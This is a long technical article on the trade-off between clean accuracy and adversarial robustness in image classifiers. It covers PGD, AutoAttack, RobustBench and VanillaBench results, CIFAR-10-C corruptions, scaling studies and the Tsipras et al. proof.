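# The accuracy-robustness trade-off in adversarially trained classifiers, and why the most attack-resistant model need not be the best on corrupted images

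## What clean, adversarial and corruption accuracy measure

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone has altered the picture to fool it. The classifier that best resists such attacks need not be the most accurate on noisy or blurred photographs. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) reports that a network was 82.7% accurate on corrupted pictures after training against very faint alterations, but only 73.8% accurate after training against alterations eight times as large, the usual size in this field. Without adversarial training, it was 74.5% accurate.

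Adversarial training addresses a known weakness of neural networks. Even if a network labels photographs well, an attacker who knows the network can work out tiny pixel changes that push it towards a wrong label. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, looks unchanged to a person. Dim light, a shaking hand or fog can also degrade a picture without any attacker. Resistance to either problem is called robustness, but Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, noted that many papers had come to use the word only for the adversarial kind.

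### Three averages

Write f for the classifier, x for a picture and y for its true label. Let correct(x, y) be 1 if f(x) = y and 0 if not, and let E stand for the average over pictures from the same source as the training data, which in practice means the average over a test set. Then

clean accuracy = E( correct(x, y) ).

Many papers say "standard accuracy" for the same thing. Robust accuracy puts a worst case inside the average:

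robust accuracy at ε = E( min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of correct(x + δ, y) ).

The change δ is a list of adjustments to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size an attacker may use. The permitted changes form a ball around the picture, and the picture counts as correct only if the classifier is right at every point of that ball. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for its public leaderboard of robust models. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum over δ outside the average over pictures. Read literally, their formula applies the same δ to every picture, which is a much weaker attack than the one researchers actually run.

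Corruption accuracy has no minimum in it:

corruption accuracy = (1/75) × the sum, over 15 corruptions c and 5 severities s, of E( correct(cₛ(x), y) ).

Here cₛ(x) is the picture after, say, fog at severity 3. Nobody searches for the fog that does this particular classifier the most harm.

Since δ = 0 is always within the budget, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Corruption accuracy can be higher or lower than robust accuracy, because fog, for example, usually changes an image by far more than the budget allows.

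*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a photograph of a panda to show how much the three measures can differ. A classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet labels the original photograph correctly. When random noise moved the picture a distance of 31.4 (in the ℓ2 norm, explained below), the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", the only wrong label the paper reports for them. But a deliberate search found a picture at distance 0.024, more than a thousand times closer, that the classifier labelled as an indri, a kind of lemur. The panda therefore adds to clean accuracy, would usually be labelled correctly in a test with noise, and counts as an error in robust accuracy at any ℓ2 budget of 0.024 or more.

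### What 8/255 and 0.5 mean in pixels

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Papers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. The images in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ norm of a change δ to an image is the size of the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the δᵢ².

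RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 steps per number if spread evenly, or half the full range if concentrated on a single number.

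Neither ball contains the other. Changing every number by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while a change that uses the whole ℓ2 budget on a single number is nearly 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ2 length of a uniform change also grows with resolution. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, changing every number by only 4 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

These budgets are a convention that Croce and colleagues took from earlier work, which had set them low enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out that the right set of changes depends on the domain and that other researchers have allowed rotations and smooth distortions, which the two norms measure badly.

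### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower the average loss L, a number that grows as the network gives the true label less probability. Accuracy itself will not do for this, since it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no hint of which way to move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

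min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ).

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum is training on whatever the attack turns up. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ budget goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
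2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which tells, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it would raise the loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: bring back to the limit any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value or left the valid range, then return to step 2.

For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ if it exceeds the budget. After a set number of steps, training updates θ on the altered images, and the attack starts again for the next batch. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

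Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, implies that training on the worst picture found lowers the worst-case loss when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, because networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In support of the method, they report that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training. They also tried training on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. When ε was large, the network overfitted to FGSM and gained no resistance to PGD.

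The network trained with PGD reached 87.3% clean accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and budget were the same each time, so robust accuracy fell only because the attacks were stronger.

### What AutoAttack adds

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial image that exists. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that methods that prove a lower bound often give values that are far too low.

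A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large positive constant leaves every predicted label the same but pushes the probabilities close to 0 and 1. The cross-entropy gradient then rounds to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to step in.

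Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes to the model:

- a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a different loss, which divides the gap between the true label's score and its strongest rival's by a second gap between scores, so that rescaling cancels out;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
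- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients at all.

If any attack in the set succeeds on an image, that image counts as a failure. Croce and Hein applied the set to 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell by only 3 points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defence had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the improved PGD attack with cross-entropy, but 0% under the full set.

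Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a tailored attack may still fool a model more often. RobustBench therefore excludes some designs whose robustness standard attacks don't measure accurately, such as classifiers with random components, and lists a lower robust accuracy whenever someone finds one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on its four adversarial tracks. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

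### Three radii

The letter ε stands for both the training radius, which is the budget of the attacks used in the training objective, and the evaluation radius, which is the budget of the attacks used to test the trained network. The two are often equal, but they can differ. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a training radius of 8 and then attacked it with a range of budgets.

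A third distance, the worst-case radius, is specific to each correctly classified picture. It is the distance to the nearest picture that the classifier gets wrong, so nobody chooses it. For the panda it is at most 0.024; a better search might find a closer error. Ford and colleagues use this distance to define robust accuracy as the share of pictures whose nearest error is further away than ε.

Robust accuracy is therefore a curve over the perturbation radius ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and can only fall or stay level as ε grows. A published figure is one point on that curve, so figures measured at different radii are of very little use for deciding which of two models is better. Croce and Hein tested a classifier called JEM-10 at two ℓ∞ radii and got 47.97% at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. A reader who saw these figures in separate papers might well think they came from two models,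 one much more robust than the other.

Robust accuracies measured under different norms also can't be compared directly. Bunzel reports that the CIFAR-10 models average 76.36% robust accuracy on the ℓ2 track and 53.44% on the ℓ∞ track. Bunzel describes the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as the weaker threat, so the higher average doesn't show that the ℓ2 models are more robust. A fair comparison holds the dataset, norm, evaluation radius and attack fixed. The ranking of two models can still depend on the radius chosen, because one may be more accurate at small radii and the other at large ones.

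### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Corruption accuracy needs a fixed set of corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built the sets that nearly everyone in this literature uses. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet and ran each through 15 algorithms, in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
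| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, giving 75 altered versions of the test set. Some corruptions, such as fog, vary from image to image. The result is ImageNet-C, and CIFAR-10-C is its counterpart for the smaller CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test a classifier on corruptions absent from its training data. They supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

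Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary score, mean corruption error, divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early network, because some corruptions are harder than others. ResNet-50's score of 76.7 therefore means that it makes about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on average, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of images. CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet to divide by, so Kireev and colleagues report the plain average given above, as RobustBench does. This average weights all 75 versions equally. In principle, Hendrycks and Dietterich would weight each corruption by how often it occurs, and most cameras encounter poor light more often than frosted glass.

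These corruptions are large compared with typical adversarial budgets. Kireev and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and only the mildest defocus blur, at 0.43, is below 0.5. Gaussian noise ranges from 2.19 to 5.34, and the strongest brightness change reaches 12.95. Distance doesn't reliably increase with severity. For elastic distortion, it falls from 7.37 at the lowest level to 4.76 at the highest.

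All 75 versions are also synthetic, meaning that a program made them from existing photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reserve the term natural distribution shift for test sets of unmodified pictures that differ from the training data because of how people collected them. Examples include ImageNetV2, which repeats the original collection of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Across 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that, after accounting for clean accuracy, robustness to synthetic changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. They call the robustness that remains after this adjustment effective robustness. The link may depend on the corruption. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution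 Shifts* (2021), performance on synthetic blur predicts performance on real blur well, and some selections of synthetic corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

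## How much clean accuracy is lost as the perturbation budget grows

Within one training recipe, a larger training radius usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10 at several radii. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy, while adversarial training under the ℓ∞ norm gave 89.64% at a radius of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. The error rate on clean images therefore rose from 7.8% with ordinary training to 20.4% at the largest radius.

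They repeated the experiment with ℓ2 budgets and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, where ordinary training gave 99.31% clean accuracy. For each budget, they also trained a network on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

| Data and norm | Radius | Clean, attacked pictures only | Clean, half and half | Robust, attacked pictures only | Robust, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
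| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 2/255 | 89.64 | 90.13 | 69.92 | 69.10 |
| | 4/255 | 86.54 | 88.27 | 57.79 | 55.60 |
| | 8/255 | 79.57 | 84.72 | 41.93 | 37.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20/255 | 91.77 | 92.04 | 84.70 | 83.94 |
| | 80/255 | 88.38 | 88.95 | 68.69 | 67.29 |
| | 320/255 | 75.75 | 81.74 | 39.76 | 34.45 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 99.36 | 99.43 | 95.05 | 95.29 |
| | 0.2 | 98.99 | 99.22 | 92.86 | 90.79 |
| | 0.3 | 97.37 | 99.17 | 89.92 | 89.51 |
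| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 99.41 | 99.35 | 97.70 | 97.60 |
| | 1.5 | 99.24 | 99.29 | 88.59 | 87.71 |
| | 2.5 | 97.79 | 99.12 | 63.73 | 60.27 |

At the smallest MNIST budgets, clean accuracy rises slightly, to 99.36% under ℓ∞ and 99.41% under ℓ2. These gains amount to five and ten more images classified correctly out of 10,000, too few to distinguish from chance. The MNIST results are better evidence that the loss of accuracy depends on the dataset. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lowers clean accuracy on MNIST by 1.9 points, whereas a budget of 8/255, almost ten times smaller, lowers it by 12.6 points on CIFAR-10.

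In each row, the attack uses the same radius as the training, so the fall from 69.92% to 41.93% on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that training with a larger radius makes a network less robust. Even a single ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 45.60%, 8.80% and 3.30% at the three ℓ2 radii.

The half-and-half columns control for the possibility that networks trained only on attacked images might lose clean accuracy just because they never see a clean image. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training on the mix recovered 5.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was still 7.5 points below the ordinary network's. Tsipras and colleagues describe the exchange as roughly proportional. That fits CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the mix sometimes recovered much more clean accuracy than it lost in robust accuracy. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, it recovered 1.8 of the 1.9 lost points and reduced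 robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

They also varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but the gain shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. They attribute the early gain to attacked images working as data augmentation, the common practice of training on altered copies so that a network relies less on accidents of a small sample. The gain was weaker on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes, possibly because ignoring tiny pixel changes helps less with photographs than with digits. The loss on the full training sets led them to suspect a real conflict between accuracy and robustness, and they proved that one exists for an artificial distribution. Other researchers attribute much of the loss to limited data.

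### One test for every network

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at each of five ℓ∞ radii, then tested each network at all five with 20-step PGD.

| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
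| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

As the training radius grows, robust accuracy at 8/255 rises, while clean accuracy falls by 11 points from the top row to the bottom. In every column except 4/255, the best network is the one whose training radius matches the attack. In the 4/255 column, the network trained at 8/255 leads by only 0.2 points.

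Raising the training radius from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points. It raises accuracy against attacks at 8/255 by 6.5 points but lowers accuracy against attacks at 1/255 by 3.7 points. The larger radius therefore helps only against large attacks and is the worse choice for anyone who expects small ones.

Small radii give a much better trade-off. Training at 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack at that radius from 57.86% to 86.80%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Hou and Liu found that the same step lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised accuracy under attack from 35.29% to 52.95%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. At 8/255, the drop in clean accuracy was 8.9 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 19.8 on CIFAR-100, so the loss at a given budget depends on the dataset.

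A bigger network does not reliably reduce the loss of clean accuracy either. With WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with far more channels per layer, the loss at a budget of 8/255 was smaller on CIFAR-10 (9.0 points) and CIFAR-100 (18.1) but larger on Tiny-ImageNet (10.0).

Training with a perturbation radius larger than the one used for evaluation can lower clean accuracy while barely improving robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 test of the training method ReBAT in which the training radius increased to 10/255 partway through. Clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

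Hou and Liu propose a single network that avoids a fixed choice of budget by taking the expected budget as an extra input and adjusting its internal features to suit. On CIFAR-10, their 18-layer version reached 93.85% accuracy on clean pictures and 45.16% on pictures attacked at 8/255, both higher than for the network trained only at 8/255. It was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 54.99%, against 60.40% for the ordinary network. Someone must still supply the budget, and a defender who can't tell attacked pictures from clean ones must use a single setting for both, which brings back the trade-off.

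### How far robust models trail ordinary ones

Papers on robust models seldom report what accuracy an ordinary network would have reached. Bunzel's VanillaBench supplies that figure for the robust models on RobustBench, all from 2024 or earlier. It subtracts a reference accuracy from each model's clean accuracy. One reference is the best result for an ordinary network on Papers with Code, a site that collects benchmark results. Another is the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, or with a related one if no figure had been published for the same architecture.

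| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

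The gap to the best ordinary model is a poor measure of how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have different architectures and often far more training data. Comparing models with the same architecture is more informative, though their training data and recipe can still differ. The reference accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, while RobustBench's ordinary network of that design scores 94.78% and Hou and Liu's scores 95.37%. For the 18-layer ResNet, the reference is 93.02%, two points below Hou and Liu's result. Differences of this size matter when the gap is only three or four points.

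The averages also include models that nobody would deploy. RobustBench's list for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ includes four defences with robust accuracy below 2%, and a small network with mathematically guaranteed robustness but only 44.73% clean accuracy. That network has the widest gap in VanillaBench, 54.77 points. The ten most robust models on the track average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model, so the present loss is considerably smaller than the table's 12-point average.

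VanillaBench's top robust accuracy on this track also needs correcting. The maximum is 64% in its chart captions but 75.28% in its text, and ten models on the leaderboard exceed 67%. The 75.28% is the accuracy of a network with MeanSparse, a step added after training, measured under AutoAttack alone. According to RobustBench, an attack adapted to that step lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, which is below the 73.71% of the unmodified network, which leads the ranking. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the best known attack, slightly below the 42.66% of the model it modifies.

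The ℓ2 track comes closest to robustness without a loss of clean accuracy. Its most robust model has 95.51% clean and 87.28% robust accuracy, and Bunzel puts its clean accuracy 0.17 points above that of the ordinarily trained reference. However, the robust model is a WideResNet-70-16, while the reference is a shallower WideResNet-40-8, because no ordinary result for the larger design was available. In all nine exact matches on this track, the robust model has lower clean accuracy, by at least 0.84 points. There is therefore good evidence that the loss is small at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but not that it is zero.

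### Why the most robust models are also among the most accurate

On a leaderboard the trade-off can seem to run backwards. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four ImageNet models, all with a training radius of 4/255 and all attacked at that radius with AutoAttack:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
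| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Clean and robust accuracy rise together. The figures come from 1,000 images, so the 0.9-point difference in clean accuracy between the last two models means little, but the 8.7-point difference between the first and last is far larger than chance would explain.

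This is compatible with Hou and Liu's grid, because they changed only the radius. The models here share a radius but differ in architecture, and ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the other three. A better recipe can improve both clean and robust accuracy, while a larger radius within that recipe can still trade one for the other. A plot of clean against robust accuracy for every published model would rise mostly because architectures and data have improved, so it would not show that the trade-off had gone away.

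Additional training data alone can substantially raise both clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists two CIFAR-10 networks from the same 2024 paper, *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*. The one trained without additional images has 85.31% clean accuracy and 57.09% robust accuracy. The other was trained with 20 million additional images produced by a generative model, and it reaches 92.16% and 67.73% even though it has six fewer layers.

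Another kind of improvement on the leaderboard comes from combining a robust network with an ordinary one. One such hybrid has the highest clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, 95.23%, but its robust accuracy of 68.06% is about 5.7 points below the leader's.

### How far scale has moved the limit

The current CIFAR-10 leader came out of an attempt to find out how much more data and computing power could achieve. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on as many as 100 million synthetic images each. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

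L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. L combines clean and adversarial loss because the training method balances the two.

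According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset, and a network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, beat it by about one point of robust accuracy. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy in a run that took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher than that of the early network from Mądry and colleagues.

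But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The estimate extrapolates about a billionfold beyond their largest run, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes current methods, and a better training algorithm or architecture could change the formula's constants. Still, scaling alone seems unlikely to close the gap on CIFAR-10.

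The ceiling may exist because some permitted changes alter an image's true label, although the usual budgets rest on the assumption that none do. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. They showed the attacked versions to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people saw the same wrong object, and the rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

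If people correctly classified every attacked image that the model did, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Invalid test images therefore explain part of the apparent shortfall at 8/255, but most of the model's errors remain after they are removed.

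The sample was only three participants, all from the research team, so the agreement between 90.46% and the ceiling could be partly luck. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the participants, so the human figure doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks designed for them. The finding that some pictures no longer fit their labels is more reliable, since anyone can check it by looking at the pictures.

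Outside CIFAR-10, the largest recent gain came from building adversarial training into a model from the start. OpenAI's CLIP learns to match web images with captions and can then sort photographs into classes it was not trained on, a task called zero-shot classification. Earlier work made CLIP robust by adding a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet afterwards, partly because adversarial training from scratch needs 5 to 10 times as much computation. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, from scratch on attacked images from a collection of about a billion web images.

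ΔCLIP has 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, while the strongest OpenAI CLIP in the comparison has 76.6% and 0%. The 1.8-point gap may well understate how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is also a larger model with different training data and partly synthetic captions, and Wang and colleagues give no result for an ordinary model of the same size on the same data. The result does show that one model can combine high robust accuracy with clean accuracy near that of a widely used ordinary model.

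Clean accuracy on ImageNet can also overstate the general accuracy of a CLIP model that received extra training on ImageNet. One such model in the same comparison, TeCoA, scored 80.1% on clean ImageNet pictures, above the original CLIP's 75.5%. On ObjectNet, which TeCoA had not trained on, it scored 47.6%, down from the original's 68.9%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another method, PMG-AFT, which had higher clean accuracy than the original CLIP on ImageNet but much smaller gains in robustness on variants of ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the model having partly memorised ImageNet. The paper's own method, which does the adversarial training on noisy web pictures and captions, gave better results overall.

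Much of the lost accuracy may be recoverable without full retraining. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) introduces R-Adapt, whose versions keep 64% to 67% clean accuracy in zero-shot tests, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier robust models. The version that needs no further training averages 48.4% robust accuracy, about the same as TeCoA's 48.2%. At least some of the clean accuracy lost with the earlier methods was therefore not necessary for that level of robustness.

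## The proof by Tsipras and colleagues that the two goals can conflict

Experiments can't rule out a better training method that would avoid the loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues therefore looked for a case simple enough to allow a proof. They showed that on an artificial data distribution, every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack, regardless of how it is trained.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

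Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features comes independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number.

Take p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A classifier that reads only x₁, the strong feature, is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, because the feature's mean is 0.03 above or below zero while its standard deviation is 1.

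Together, though, the weak features are better than the strong one. Their average still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. It has the wrong sign only when it lands more than three standard deviations from its mean. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then

clean accuracy of the average = Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.9%.

### The example under attack

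Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ budget). The best attack on the average subtracts εy from each weak feature. This moves the mean of the average from ηy to (η − ε)y, so robust accuracy is Φ((η − ε)√d). The strong feature is always +1 or −1, and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign, so the classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy at every budget below 1.

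The last column below is for a classifier that uses both sources. It averages the weak features, adds 0.01 if x₁ is positive or subtracts 0.01 if x₁ is negative, and outputs the sign of the result.

| Budget ε | Average of weak features | Strong feature alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% | 99.1% |
| 0.0136 | 95.0% | 95% | 98.3% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% | 95.3% |
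| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% | 80.7% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% | 2.2% |

The average has higher robust accuracy than the strong feature up to a budget of about ε = 0.0136, after which the strong feature does better. Combining them gives higher robust accuracy than either alone at small budgets, but the combination becomes less accurate than the strong feature just above 0.02 and has almost no robust accuracy at 0.06.

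A change of 0.06 is small compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1. The attack works because it pushes all 10,000 features in the same direction, whereas random changes of that size would mostly cancel out in the average.

### The theorem and its proof

A cleverer combination might seem able to keep 99.9% clean accuracy and still resist the attack at 0.06. Theorem 2.1 rules this out. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this distribution, and the budget ε is at least 2η, then

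robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, not a change to a picture as before. With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

For any classifier, let α be its error rate on clean examples whose strong feature matches the label, and β its error rate on those whose strong feature does not, each averaged over the two labels.

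1. The strong feature is right on a share p of examples, so the clean error rate is pα + (1 − p)β. By assumption this is at most δ.
2. The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ alone. The weak features had mean ηy and now have mean −ηy, with the same variance. They follow exactly the distribution of the other class.
3. Consider an attacked example with y = +1 and x₁ = +1. Its strong feature is right, and its weak features now have mean −η. A clean example with y = −1 and a wrong strong feature has the same distribution, so the classifier must answer +1 equally often on both. That answer is an error on the clean example and correct on the attacked one. The same holds with the signs reversed, so the classifier is right on attacked examples of this kind with probability β.
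4. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability α on attacked examples whose strong feature is wrong.
5. Accuracy under this attack is therefore pβ + (1 − p)α. Since p is at least ½, 1 − p is no larger than p²/(1 − p), and so pβ + (1 − p)α ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − p)β + pα] ≤ pδ/(1 − p).

Robust accuracy counts the worst change within the budget, so it can't be higher than accuracy under this particular attack.

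Tsipras and colleagues point out that the bound is tight at δ = 0.05, where the strong feature alone reaches the limit of 95%. The combined classifier in the table also comes very close to its limit. Its clean error rate of 0.117% gives a ceiling of 2.22%, and its robust accuracy at 0.06 is 2.16%. Between 95% and 100% clean accuracy, each extra point lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points.

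The attacker in this proof needs to know the label but nothing about the classifier, because the same shift defeats every accurate classifier. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

The proof also doesn't involve a training set. The conflict remains even when the distribution is known perfectly, so more data can't remove it. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with a result by Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs many more examples but unlimited data would allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

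The proof applies to classifiers of any form, although later work sometimes describes it as restricted. For example, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) presents it as a result about linear classifiers and contrasts it with the paper's own theorem about unrestricted ones. The averaging classifier is linear, but steps 1 to 5 also hold for a deep network, a lookup table or a randomized classifier.

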